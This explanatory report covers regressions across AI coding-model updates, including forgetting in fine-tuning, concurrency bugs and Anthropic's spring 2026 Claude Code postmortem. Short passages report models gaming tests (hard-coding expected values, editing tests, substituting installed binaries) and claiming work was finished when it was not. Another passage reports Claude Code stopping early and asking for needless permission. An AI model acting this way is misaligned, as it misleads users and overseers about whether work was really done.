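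The damage also depends on the training method. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce example answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers and is trained to make the high-reward ones more likely. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *Retaining by Doing*, using Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Supervised fine-tuning on a general-knowledge test raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on that test by 11 points but lowered its scores on other tasks, including mathematics and safety, by an average of 38.5 points. Reinforcement learning raised the test score by almost 15 points, with no average loss on the other tasks.

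The researchers attributed the difference to whether the model learned from its own answers. They removed other features of reinforcement learning one at a time, and the model still forgot little. When they used supervised fine-tuning but had the model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data, most of the forgetting disappeared. A model already assigns fairly high probability to its own answers, so learning from them requires a smaller change.

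The results are less clear for commercial training, which combines many stages. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) compared published models with the versions they started from, covering almost 30 cases of further training. They counted the questions that went from right to wrong and subtracted an estimate of how many had been lucky guesses. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, well below what many earlier experiments had suggested. Training a model to follow instructions tended to improve its mathematics but make it forget some factual and cultural knowledge. Among models trained to reason, forgetting was similar after supervised and reinforcement learning, so the large advantage in the smaller experiments may not carry over to full releases.

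Some of the measured forgetting was a change in behaviour. For example, a model specialised for programming might answer a question about a US president and then carry on writing code, which made it hard for the grader to find the answer. Adding a few examples to the prompt reduced the problem.

### Whether KL divergence predicts the damage

A developer cannot test every skill a model had before an update, so a warning sign that needs only the new task would be useful. The main candidate is KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved. For one request, with the sum running over all possible answers, it is:

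KL = Σ *p*_old × ln(*p*_old / *p*_new)

The result is zero if the probabilities have not changed. In the backticks example, it is 0.46 for the chat request, which the developer trained on, and 0.11 for the request from a program.

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, claim that the shift in a model's outputs on a new task, measured by KL divergence, is enough to predict how much it forgets about old tasks. They first tested this on a small network that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much worse it became at recognising clothing. KL divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting. They also worked out which training labels would give perfect accuracy on the digits with the smallest possible shift. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than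 reinforcement learning did, which suggests that the size of the shift matters more than the training method. The figure fell to 71% in language models, a drop they attributed to noisy measurements.

Chen, Razin and colleagues tested the same idea and found a correlation of only 0.52, so a straight line would explain about 27% of the variation. Much of that correlation probably reflects the difference between the two training methods, since reinforcement learning produced small shifts and little forgetting, while supervised fine-tuning usually produced more of both. Within supervised fine-tuning, a larger shift could come with less forgetting. One small Llama model shifted by 39 and lost 35 points on other tasks, but when trained on a different set of answers it shifted by 48 and lost 29. The researchers estimated each shift from 100 examples, so noise may also have affected their result.

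Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a result in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* that seems to directly contradict Shenfeld and colleagues' claim, but they measured KL divergence on the old tasks, while the claim concerns the new one. They trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on science questions. The version trained with reinforcement learning had a larger KL divergence from the original than the version trained with supervised fine-tuning alone, yet it kept more of its old skills. It also kept about 68% of the attention heads (components that draw on earlier tokens) that the original had relied on for the task, compared with 52% for the supervised version. The reinforcement learning started from the supervised model, so they did not compare the two methods separately.

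KL divergence is therefore a reasonable warning sign for a developer who has both sets of weights, but a small value does not guarantee that the model kept its old skills. Customers of a hosted model usually can't calculate it.

### Negative flips in six updates

Sheng and Lu looked for a warning sign that works on individual tasks. They studied six updates to open models, such as Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 to Qwen3. Average accuracy rose in every update, by between 4 and 29 percentage points, but each also produced negative flips, which are tasks the old version got right and the new version got wrong. The coding tests were HumanEval, which asks for short Python functions, and MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises.

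| Benchmark | Problems | Solved by the old version | Negative flips per update |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HumanEval** | 164 | 43–125 | 10–17 |
| **MBPP** | 500 | 121–296 | 17–40 |

Given these ranges, the negative flip rate of any one update must be between 8% and 40% on HumanEval and between 6% and 33% on MBPP.

Sheng and Lu tested whether the flips were problems that the old version had only just managed to solve. They ranked the problems by the old model's confidence in its answers, then scored each ranking by how often it placed a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen problem that did not flip. Guessing would score 0.5. In the five updates between versions of similar strength, the rankings scored between 0.44 and 0.64 on HumanEval, too close to guessing for a programmer to use them to find the problems at risk.

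Other signals worked for some updates and failed for others. Likelihood drift, for example, compares the probabilities the two versions assign to the new version's answer. On HumanEval it scored 0.80 for the update from Qwen2 to Qwen2.5 but only 0.59 for the update from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, where the new model's confidence scored 0.81. Measures based on likelihood or KL divergence helped most often on code, but no signal was best throughout, and combining several rarely improved on the best one. With so few flips per update, some of these differences could be due to chance, and Sheng and Lu say that the HumanEval results need confirmation on larger samples.

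In their main comparison, Sheng and Lu used only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and switched off reasoning in the one that offered it. They could not include hosted models because most of their signals depend on internal values that providers do not expose. A hosted coding model can reason at length, run the tests and correct its mistakes, so its flip rate could be quite different.

### A deadlock that passes its tests

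HumanEval and MBPP score a program by running it against a set of tests. This works well for a function that does the same thing every time, but badly for concurrent programs, which run several sequences of instructions, called threads, at once. The outcome of a concurrent program can depend on the timing of its threads.

The following Java method moves money between two bank accounts. The keyword `synchronized` makes a thread take a lock on an account, and any other thread that needs the same lock has to wait.

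```java
void transfer(Account from, Account to, int amount) {
    synchronized (from) {
        synchronized (to) {
            from.balance -= amount;
            to.balance += amount;
        }
    }
}
```

Suppose one thread moves money from account A to account B while another moves money from B to A.

| Step | Thread 1 | Thread 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **1** | Locks A | |
| **2** | | Locks B |
| **3** | Waits for B | |
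| **4** | | Waits for A |

Each thread now holds the lock that the other needs, so both wait forever in a deadlock. This happens only if the second thread starts during the gap between the first thread's two locks. If both start at random moments within the same millisecond and the gap lasts a microsecond, they deadlock in about 0.2% of runs, so a test run 100 times would still have an 82% chance of passing every time. A programmer can fix the method by making every thread lock the account with the lower number first.

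The faulty version compiles and will probably pass its tests. The model that wrote it might even spot the fault if shown the code. Jain and Purandare (2025), in *Assessing Large Language Models in Comprehending and Verifying Concurrent Programs*, found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o were good at identifying deadlocks and data races (conflicting access to the same data) in existing programs, but struggled when they had to account for processors that reorder memory operations. Spotting a deadlock on request is easier than avoiding one while writing something else, because the request tells the model what to look for. A new release could therefore get better at producing code that compiles, passing tests or finding deadlocks, and still write code that deadlocks as often as before.

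### Measuring concurrency bugs

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, tested whether models can write concurrent code that works under any timing. They asked 23 models to solve 115 problems in Java, 43 from a textbook and 72 variants of those. They ran each program that compiled through Java Pathfinder, a model checker, where "model" means a representation of the program's possible states, not an AI model. The checker tries different orders in which the threads could run and looks for errors in each. For the bank transfer, it would try the order in the table above and report the deadlock, however rare that order is in practice.

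The number of possible orders grows very quickly, so the researchers limited the number of threads, the running time and the search depth. A program passed if the checker found no errors within those limits.

| Model | Solved on the first attempt | Solved in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-4o** | 69 of 115 (60%) | 95 of 115 (83%) |
| **GPT-5** | 89 of 115 (77%) | 105 of 115 (91%) |
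| **Claude Opus 4.1** | 78 of 115 (68%) | 91 of 115 (79%) |
| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 76 of 115 (66%) | 85 of 115 (74%) |

GPT-5 did clearly better than the older GPT-4o, but this does not show that it had become better at avoiding deadlocks. The published error counts list two deadlocks for GPT-5 and one for GPT-4o, and they do not cover all of either model's failures. Some of the reported deadlocks may also differ from the bank example, in which two threads block each other. The paper's sample report appears to show idle threads waiting for work that never arrives, which would also keep the program from ending.

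The errors listed for Claude Opus 4.1 add up to its 37 failures. Only one was a compilation error, five were deadlocks, seven were race conditions and nine were other crashes. The remaining 15 came from the checker or its environment, for example because it ran out of resources, so the benchmark may understate how well Opus 4.1 did.

A program can also pass the checker and still be wrong. Huang and colleagues read 115 of the passing programs and confirmed 106 as correct. In some of the other nine, threads failed to interact or the program used the wrong variables. The checker also had to reject programs that never started a second thread, since these can't deadlock but don't do what the prompt asked.

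Sonar, a company that sells code-analysis software, has published figures for more closely spaced releases. It gives models thousands of Java tasks and uses its own product to search the answers for known faulty patterns, without running the code. Carlsen-Phelan's article for the company, *GPT-5.5's biggest blind spot*, lists concurrency bugs per million lines of code.

| Model | Concurrency bugs per million lines |
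|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1 High** | 241 |
| **GPT-5.2 High** | 470 |
| **GPT-5.5** | 170 |
| **Gemini 3.0 Pro** | 69 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 129 |
| **Claude Opus 4.5 Thinking** | 133 |

The rate almost doubled from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, then fell by nearly two-thirds by GPT-5.5. A team that moved from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 could easily have missed the increase, because ordinary tests rarely trigger these bugs. For example, a thread that pauses while holding a lock makes no difference until another thread needs the same lock.

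Sonar has a commercial interest in bugs that tests miss, and its figures count suspicious patterns, not observed failures. The figures also depend on how much code a model writes, since padding a program with harmless code lowers its bugs per line. GPT-5.5 is listed without an effort setting, so the drop from GPT-5.2 High may partly reflect a different setting. None of the three patterns that Carlsen-Phelan explains is the opposite-order locking in the bank example, so the figures measure concurrency bugs in general and are weak evidence about that kind of deadlock.

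### Compilation, and the case of Opus 4.7

Leading models can now easily get a short program to compile, but building a large existing project can still be hard for them. *CompileBench* (Grabowski, 2025) tested 19 models on 15 tasks that involved building working programs from the source code of real open-source projects, using a Linux terminal. For curl, a tool for transferring data over the internet, 96% of first attempts succeeded with standard settings. The success rate fell to 2% when the models had to build a self-contained version for a different type of processor. Only Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded, using a sequence of 36 commands that included downloading and building four other libraries. Gemini 2.5 Pro produced a program for the right processor, but it was not self-contained.

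These results date from September 2025, and the models that did best have since had several successors. CompileBench mostly compared models from different companies rather than successive versions of one model, so it does not show whether any update made a model worse at compiling software.

No public test appears to document a release that became better at deadlocks or compilation and worse at something else. The closest case is Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic launched in 2026 with statements from customers who praised its work on long coding jobs. According to Skool's *Opus 4.7 drops against backdrop of criticism*, a summary of such feedback, the software company Warp said the model had solved a "tricky concurrency bug" that Opus 4.6 had failed to solve. This is a single bug, described by a business partner, and the summary does not specify whether it was a deadlock.

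The loss is better documented than the gain. On MRCR v2, which tests finding particular passages in a very long text, Opus 4.7 scored 59.2% with texts of about 256,000 tokens, down from 91.9% for Opus 4.6. Anthropic had presented this kind of retrieval as one of Opus 4.6's strengths, so some customers may have chosen that model for it. The blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 2*, understood that Opus 4.6 had reached its score by reasoning at great length, in a way that Opus 4.7 did not support. If so, the drop came more from the missing option than from a lost ability, but customers who depended on long documents would have been worse off either way.

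### Tests that disappeared from the code

Programmers often give a model tests along with a request so that they can check the result. The model may write correct code but leave the tests out. Jacopin (2026) found in *Co-Located Tests, Better AI Code* that this problem appeared in some releases and disappeared in others.

Jacopin asked models to write a priority queue, a data structure that returns the most urgent item first. The Python prompt included doctests, which are short examples with expected results, written inside a function's description. In Rust, the tests were in a separate block below the main code.

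| Model | Language | Tests from the prompt that the model kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 3** | Python | All |
| **Claude Haiku 3.5** | Python | None |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | Python | All |
| **Claude Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5** | Rust | None |
| **Claude Opus 4.6** | Rust | All |

The three older Opus models wrote Rust code that compiled, so they could still program in Rust. Jacopin's explanation is that they treated the tests as a description of what to build, not as text to copy into the answer. The cheaper Haiku 4.5 kept all the Rust tests, so a more capable model did not necessarily keep more of them.

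A programmer who replaces a file with the model's answer loses the file's tests. Rust's test command reports success when it finds no tests, so an automatic check might not reveal the loss. A later update could then break the code unnoticed.

Jacopin used only one programming task, and the Rust results for Opus 4, 4.1 and 4.5 come from a single run of each model, which may not be representative. Mistral Medium kept every Rust test in 50 runs, but dropped all of them in the batch of single runs that also supplied the older Opus results, though that batch used a smaller set of tests. The change in Opus 4.6 is more convincing than any one of the earlier results, because three successive versions had behaved alike and Opus 4.6 kept every test in ten runs, even though it wrote six different programs. The difference in prompts may still explain part of the change.

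### Passing tests without doing the work

A model can also leave the tests in place but pass them without solving the problem. Reinforcement learning can encourage this. If training rewards a model whenever the tests pass, a shortcut that passes them gets the same reward as a real solution. The model may then become more likely to take shortcuts on other tasks.

Anthropic described an early case in its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. The model sometimes wrote code that just returned the values a test expected, and sometimes changed the test to match its faulty code. A user who saw only that the tests had passed would have thought the task was complete.

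GPT-5-mini did something similar on a CompileBench task that required building a 2003 version of GNU Coreutils, a collection of basic commands for handling files. When the model could not get the old code to compile, it filled the output folder with links to the versions already installed on the machine. Grabowski called this cheating, and the benchmark's checks marked the attempt as failed. The model did not hide the substitution in its reasoning, where it described the links as a "practical fallback". But a check that only ran the commands could have passed the attempt, since the installed versions work.

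An improvement can look larger or smaller depending on whether the tester catches these shortcuts. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, though it did not consider either figure robust. Because the gap is so large, a comparison between GPT-5.6 Sol and an earlier release would mean little without knowing how the tester scored cheating for each.

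## Claude Code's decline in March and April 2026

In the spring of 2026 Claude Code got worse for many users, and Anthropic eventually traced the problem to the harness. The serving faults of August 2025 had arisen on servers that only Anthropic could inspect, but Claude Code runs on the user's machine and logs each session there, so users could try to measure this decline themselves.

The best-known attempt came from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in AMD's AI group. She filed a complaint in Claude Code's public issue tracker on 2 April, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. She wrote that Claude "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering", a remark that PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* put in its headline. She said that Claude ignored instructions, suggested incorrect fixes and claimed to have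 finished work that it had not, and that the decline began in February.

### What the logs recorded

Laurenzo's complaint included a statistical report, which Claude Opus 4.6 had written from the logs of 6,852 sessions between 30 January and 1 April. The logs contained 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning. Ben Vanik posted the full report as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026). He calls the data his own, so the figures may mostly describe one programmer's work. But TechRadar noted Laurenzo's statement that every senior engineer on her team had reported similar experiences.

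| Measure | 30 January–12 February | 13 February–7 March | 8–23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| **File reads per edit** | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| **Edits to files Claude had not recently read** | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| **Visible self-corrections per 1,000 tool calls** | 8.2 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| **User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls** | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

A model that edits a file without reading it can duplicate existing code or insert a new function between an old one and the comment that explains it, and both errors occurred in these sessions.

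The early figures come from a much smaller sample. Claude's 72 edits to unread files in the first period imply about 1,160 edits in total, compared with about 14,900 between 8 and 23 March. Vanik also ran more sessions at once in early March, with five to ten or more across ten projects, compared with one to three in February. Some of the later sessions may have involved different tasks or had less supervision.

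Vanik wrote a script to catch Claude when it tried to stop early, asked for unnecessary permission or blamed a failure on someone else's code. The script caught 173 cases between 8 and 25 March and none before. This is one of the most striking figures but probably the weakest, because the earlier zero may only mean that the script was not running yet. Vanik added each phrase to the script after Claude had used it, and the report describes the script as unnecessary in the good period.

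### Less reasoning, or only less visible reasoning

The report blamed the decline on shallower reasoning. This was hard to check because Claude Code stopped storing the text of Claude's reasoning between 5 and 12 March. Each reasoning block still had a signature, a string of characters whose length had a 0.97 correlation with the length of the reasoning across 7,146 blocks that had both text and a signature. From the signatures, the report estimated that the median block had shrunk from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month. The estimate was 560 for the first days of March and 600 after 12 March.

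Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code at Anthropic, replied on the issue and on Hacker News (as bcherny). He said that hiding the reasoning changed only the display, not how much Claude reasoned. The report's own estimates of the amount of reasoning did not fall when the text disappeared, which supports him on this point.

Cherny also suggested that the missing text had skewed Claude's analysis of the logs. That can't explain the drop in February, because the logs still contained all the text until 4 March. He named two other changes that could have reduced the reasoning. On 9 February, with the launch of Opus 4.6, Claude Code had adopted adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to reason instead of giving it a fixed budget. Anthropic had also lowered the default reasoning effort in early March, too late to affect the February results.

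### Three changes to the harness

In its 23 April postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic identified three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

| Change | In force | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Default effort lowered from high to medium** | 4 March–7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| **Earlier reasoning discarded on every turn** | 26 March–10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
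| **Word limits in the system prompt** | 16–20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The first two overlapped for 12 days, so a user who resumed an old session in that time could have had both problems at once. None of the three was active between 10 and 16 April. Fortune (2026) reported a backlash from heavy users during that gap, on 14 April, though the complaints may have taken time to reach the press.

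Anthropic deliberately lowered the default effort from high to medium because, at high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that Claude Code appeared to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but much faster answers. Anthropic announced the change in a Claude Code dialog box, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default. One user told Cherny that he had not noticed the change until the quality "nosedived", and that repairing the damage had taken about a day. Anthropic later called the change the wrong trade-off, restored the high default for existing models, and gave Opus 4.7 an even higher one.

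Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving computing power. Techzine reported that Thariq Shihipar of the Claude Code team denied that the company weakened its models to cope with peak demand. In Vanik's logs from 8 March, the estimated reasoning was shortest at 7 p.m. and 9 p.m. Pacific time, and it was longer during working hours than outside them. That could reflect the load on Anthropic's servers, but the kind of work may also have varied with the hour. In the postmortem, Anthropic repeated that it never intentionally degrades its models. However, it had lowered the default effort to medium knowing from its own tests that this would reduce quality somewhat, so the statement is true only if "models" excludes the settings that Anthropic chooses for them.

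### The caching fault, turn by turn

The second change was meant to make returning to an old session cheaper. Claude Code sends the whole conversation with every request. According to Anthropic, the servers avoid reprocessing all of it by keeping a temporary copy, or cache, of what they have already processed. They compare each new request with the cache from the beginning and reuse everything up to the first difference.

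At the time, the cache for a Claude Code session expired after an hour without use, so the servers had to process the full conversation when the next message arrived. Cherny said this could use up a significant part of a subscriber's allowance in a session of 900,000 tokens, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping*. Researchers at the University of Washington's SyFI TraceLab later estimated that users in their sample would have spent up to 15.8% less if caches had not expired between messages.

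Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The cache would already have expired, so shortening the request would not cause an extra cache miss. Claude Code was supposed to do this once per break and then keep new reasoning, but a bug made it keep sending the server instructions to remove earlier reasoning for the rest of the session.

Suppose a programmer asks Claude why an online shop refunds the wrong amounts, then returns two hours later. The table shows an invented continuation of the session.

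| Turn | What happens | Reasoning since the break that Claude should have at the start | Reasoning it has |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2** | The programmer asks for a fix. Claude reasons that it must not change the shared rounding function, because invoices depend on it, and edits the refund code. | None yet | None |
| **3** | The programmer asks for a test, and Claude writes one. | Turn 2 | None |
| **4** | The test fails, and the programmer asks Claude to repair the code. | Turns 2 and 3 | None |

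At turn 4, Claude can still see the test, the error message and its edit to the refund code, but not its reason for leaving the rounding function alone. It might now change that function and break the invoices, or it might work out the same reason again, which would look repetitive to the programmer.

Claude normally kept its new reasoning within a turn, even after several tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Context editing*, a user message starts a new turn unless it contains only tool results. So if the programmer typed a comment while Claude was running a command, the server also discarded the reasoning behind the unfinished job.

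The same bug made usage limits drain faster. The cache from turn 2 included Claude's reasoning about the rounding function, but the request for turn 3 did not, so the match ended there and the server had to reprocess everything after it. At the prices listed in Vanik's report, writing a token to the cache costs 12.5 times as much as reading it. If Claude had gone on to read 40,000 tokens of code and command output in turn 2, reprocessing them would cost as much as reading 500,000 tokens from the cache. Turn 4 would bring a similar charge for the work done in turn 3. Anthropic believes these cache misses caused the complaints about limits, but it did not publish measurements.

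Anthropic described long-idle sessions as a corner case, but they were ordinary for some users. Willison (2026) had 11 such sessions open when he read the postmortem and estimated that he spent more time in those sessions than in recently started ones.

### A new model with a harmful instruction

On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tended to write more than Opus 4.6. This helped it with hard problems but used more tokens. To shorten its output, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more.

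Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. During the investigation, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see what each did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. It didn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained or how much the score varied between runs, so outsiders can't judge how precise the figure is. It also didn't explain why the limit lowered the score. The text between tool calls may work like notes, since it stays in the conversation and the model can use it later.

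Anthropic also used the caching bug to test its automated code reviewer. When the reviewer had access to all the relevant code, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. This suggests that Opus 4.7 was better at this kind of review, although the test covered only one bug and Anthropic did not say how many attempts each model had. For the first four days after Opus 4.7's release, however, Claude Code used a prompt that made the model worse at coding. Anyone who compared it that week with their memory of Opus 4.6 was therefore also comparing different prompts.

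InfoQ reported on a Reddit user who found that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after 20 April, and who got better results by countering them. InfoQ took this as support for Anthropic's diagnosis, but the evidence is weak because the user's script also told Claude to recheck its sources, which alone could have improved the results.

### Why the checks missed the faults

Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March but could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback. Its tests had detected the effect of lower effort, but it had misjudged how much users would mind. Its original tests of the word limits were too narrow.

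The caching bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test and Anthropic's own use of Claude Code. It appeared only after a session had been idle for an hour, which a short test would not normally include. Two unrelated changes also made it harder to find. One was a server experiment that ran only inside Anthropic. The other altered how Claude Code displayed reasoning and suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so engineers could miss it even when they tested the public version. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and did not say how many users' sessions were affected.

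Anthropic promised several new controls:

- More of its staff would use the exact public build of Claude Code.
- Every change to the system prompt would go through a broad set of tests for each model, and engineers would continue to test the effect of individual lines.
- Instructions written for one model would apply only to that model.
- Changes that might reduce quality would have a trial period and a gradual release.
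- The code reviewer would be able to consult more of the surrounding code.

The third measure would have kept the word limits intended for Opus 4.7 from applying to Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Wider use of the public build might not have exposed the caching bug, since tests of that build had missed it. Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It did not promise to announce every change to the system prompt or to let users keep an earlier version of the prompt.

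### The decline that began in February

The postmortem confirmed that many users were right to complain. InfoQ writes that the symptoms in Laurenzo's report "align closely" with Anthropic's three causes, but the dates match less closely. In the weekly figures, file reads per edit fell from 6.3 in the week of 2 February to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before the first of the three changes. The ratio then fell gradually to 1.6 by the end of March. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only a week of the caching bug and none of the period with word limits.

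Lower effort could explain some of the further decline in March, but the estimated length of Claude's reasoning hardly changed after 4 March. Perhaps Vanik had chosen his own effort setting, or the estimate was too crude to show the difference.

Adaptive thinking is a more likely cause of the February drop, and the postmortem does not mention it. Later in the Hacker News thread, Cherny examined five transcripts from a user who had set effort to high. In several turns, Claude had invented facts, including a version number and a list of software packages. Cherny found that it had produced no reasoning in those turns, while the turns with deep reasoning were correct. He said adaptive thinking seemed to allocate too little reasoning to some turns, and suggested turning it off while Anthropic investigated. One user reported a huge improvement, but another had similar problems even with adaptive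 thinking off.

Five transcripts can't show how often this happened, or whether it caused the decline in Laurenzo's data. Another possible cause is Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. At least the first days of the report's "good" period must have involved an earlier model, and the report does not separate the two models' data. The work may also have changed, since programmers often read more code at the start of a project. Telling these explanations apart would require repeating the same tasks on both models, with adaptive thinking on and off.

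### Users with their own harness

Anthropic said that the three changes affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building programs on the same harness) and Cowork, a product that runs on the SDK. They did not affect the API, because teams that called it from their own programs chose the effort level, wrote the system prompt and decided which parts of the conversation to send. Teams that had built programs with the Agent SDK were exposed to the changes, even if their customers never saw the name Claude Code.

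This also helped users narrow down the cause. If Claude repeatedly did well on a task through the API but badly through Claude Code, with the same model and effort level, the problem was probably in the harness. But a separate harness would not necessarily have avoided the problem that Cherny found, since adaptive thinking also left the amount of reasoning up to the model when used through the API.

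Teams that write their own harness have to manage the conversation history themselves and can make a similar mistake. Anthropic warns that with newer Claude models, editing earlier messages can invalidate the reasoning saved after them. Even a system prompt that includes the current time can have this effect, because it changes with every request.

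## Newer Claude models and another program's editing tool, July 2026

Anthropic's own harness had made Claude worse in the spring of 2026, but a new model can also cause trouble in other developers' harnesses, even if it works well in Claude Code. One example is Pi, an open-source coding tool that runs models from several providers. In *Better Models*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) reported on 4 July that Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 sometimes added invented fields when they called Pi's edit tool, which older Claude models did not do. Ronacher came across the problem while working on Pi. He had expected such mistakes from small models but not from Anthropic's most capable ones.

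### A correct edit in an invalid call

To change a file in Pi, a model sends the file's path and a list of edits. Each edit contains the text to replace (`oldText`) and its replacement (`newText`). The two calls below change an invented file. The second includes an extra field that Ronacher saw.

| Valid call | Invalid call |
|---|---|
| `{ "path": "refunds.py",` | `{ "path": "refunds.py",` |
| `"edits": [ {` | `"edits": [ {` |
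| `"oldText": "fee = 2",` | `"oldText": "fee = 2",` |
| `"newText": "fee = 3"` | `"newText": "fee = 3",` |
| | `"requireUnique": true` |
| `} ] }` | `} ] }` |

Pi checks each call against a schema, a formal description of the fields a tool accepts. The schema allowed only `oldText` and `newText` in an edit, so Pi rejected the whole second call and asked the model to try again. In the invalid calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte. Pi could have made the edit by ignoring the extra field.

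However, a harness can't determine whether an unknown field matters. `requireUnique` looks like a condition, perhaps that Pi should change the text only if it occurs once in the file. Another invalid call contained empty `oldText2` and `newText2` fields. If they had contained text, ignoring them would have silently dropped a second edit.

A rejected call usually only adds time and tokens, because the model receives the error and sends the edit again. If each attempt failed independently 20% of the time, Pi would need an average of 1.25 attempts per edit. A benchmark that counts finished tasks might not detect the problem.

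### What Ronacher tested

Ronacher could not reproduce the fault by just asking Opus 4.8 to edit a file. It appeared in longer sessions, where the model had already read files and diagnosed a problem before it wrote an edit of several lines. Only some of these sessions triggered it, and he needed transcripts from another programmer, Petr Baudis, to see it himself.

| Test of Opus 4.8 | Calls that failed |
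|---|---|
| **Single prompt in a new session** | None |
| **Baudis's session, continued** | About 20% |
| **Earlier reasoning removed from the history** | About half as many |
| **Strict schema enforcement switched on** | None |

The 20% failure rate comes from one user's session, which Ronacher used because it triggered the fault, so it is weak evidence of how often Pi users encountered the problem. He also did not list the older models he tried or publish the number of runs, which matters for his claim that those models were free of the fault. A model that failed 2% of the time would have a 67% chance of making no mistakes in 20 runs, while one that failed 20% of the time would almost certainly make at least one. Even a modest test could therefore show that Opus 4.8 was worse than its predecessors, but not that they never failed.

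Removing the earlier reasoning helped, but Ronacher did not explain why. The reasoning may have steered the model towards the extra fields, or the shorter history may have made the format easier to follow. Removing it is still an unattractive remedy, because a bug that did the same thing in Claude Code that spring made the tool forgetful.

### Training fitted to one harness

Ronacher's main hypothesis is that Anthropic now trains its models in Claude Code or something very like it, and that this has made them worse at using other tools. He examined the compressed code that Anthropic distributes and found that Claude Code's edit tool has a flatter format than Pi's.

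| Purpose | Claude Code | Pi |
|---|---|---|
| **File to change** | `file_path` | `path` |
| **Text to replace** | `old_string` | `oldText`, inside a list |
| **Replacement** | `new_string` | `newText`, inside a list |
| **Optional setting** | `replace_all` | None |

He also found that Claude Code repairs many malformed calls, mostly without reporting them. It accepts alternative field names, such as `path` for `file_path` and `old_str` for `old_string`. It also converts values of the wrong type and fixes broken Unicode characters. It discards fields it does not recognise, so it would have accepted an edit with a stray `requireUnique` at the end.

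The first part of the hypothesis is that these repairs keep reinforcement learning from discouraging stray fields. Suppose one attempt at a task contains a clean edit and another contains the same edit with a stray field. If the harness discards the field, both attempts finish the task and earn the same reward. If it instead rejected the field, the second attempt would take longer and might fail.

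That explains how a bad habit could survive training, and Ronacher's second idea addresses where it came from. Training with Claude Code's edit tool may have made the models strongly inclined to add one optional field after the replacement text, which in Claude Code is `replace_all`. Pi has no equivalent field, so the model has learned no name for it and generates a plausible one each time. This would explain why the names varied, including `matchCase`, `in_file`, `notes` and `cost`, and why the fields appeared at the end of the edit.

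The training could then help the models in Claude Code but hurt them in Pi, which would be another case of the interference between skills seen in other releases. The change would also be recent. Ronacher had found that Opus 4.5 adapted exceptionally well to other edit tools when it launched, and he had expected later models to keep improving at this.

### Other explanations

The hypothesis fits the symptoms, but Anthropic's training environments are not public, so outsiders cannot check whether they contain Claude Code or its repairs. They could test part of the hypothesis by giving Pi a flat edit tool with Claude Code's field names and continuing Baudis's session. If the stray fields disappeared, the unfamiliar format would be the likely cause. Ronacher does not report such a test.

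Pi's format may also be difficult to write. Anthropic's *implement tool use* shows that the instructions placed before a conversation tell Claude to write plain strings as they are but lists and objects in JSON, a strict data format. In Claude Code the replacement text can therefore appear as ordinary text, while in Pi the model has to write it inside a JSON list and mark every line break and quotation mark with a backslash. After several hundred tokens of this, it must write either a brace to end the edit or a comma to introduce another field, and the stray fields appeared at that point. Older models faced the same difficulty in Pi, so the format can explain the decline only if the newer models handle it worse.

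Willison (2026), in *Better Models*, his short commentary on Ronacher's article, notes that OpenAI trains its models to use its own editing tool, `apply_patch`. If training on one tool were enough to cause the fault, the Codex models should have been vulnerable too. Ronacher tested every Codex model except version 5.6, which was not available to him, and found no such regression. Perhaps OpenAI's training tolerates fewer malformed calls. Its servers may also prevent them, since the response format that OpenAI published for its open models includes a marker that can switch on JSON enforcement during a tool call. Ronacher did not establish whether the hosted Codex models work this way.

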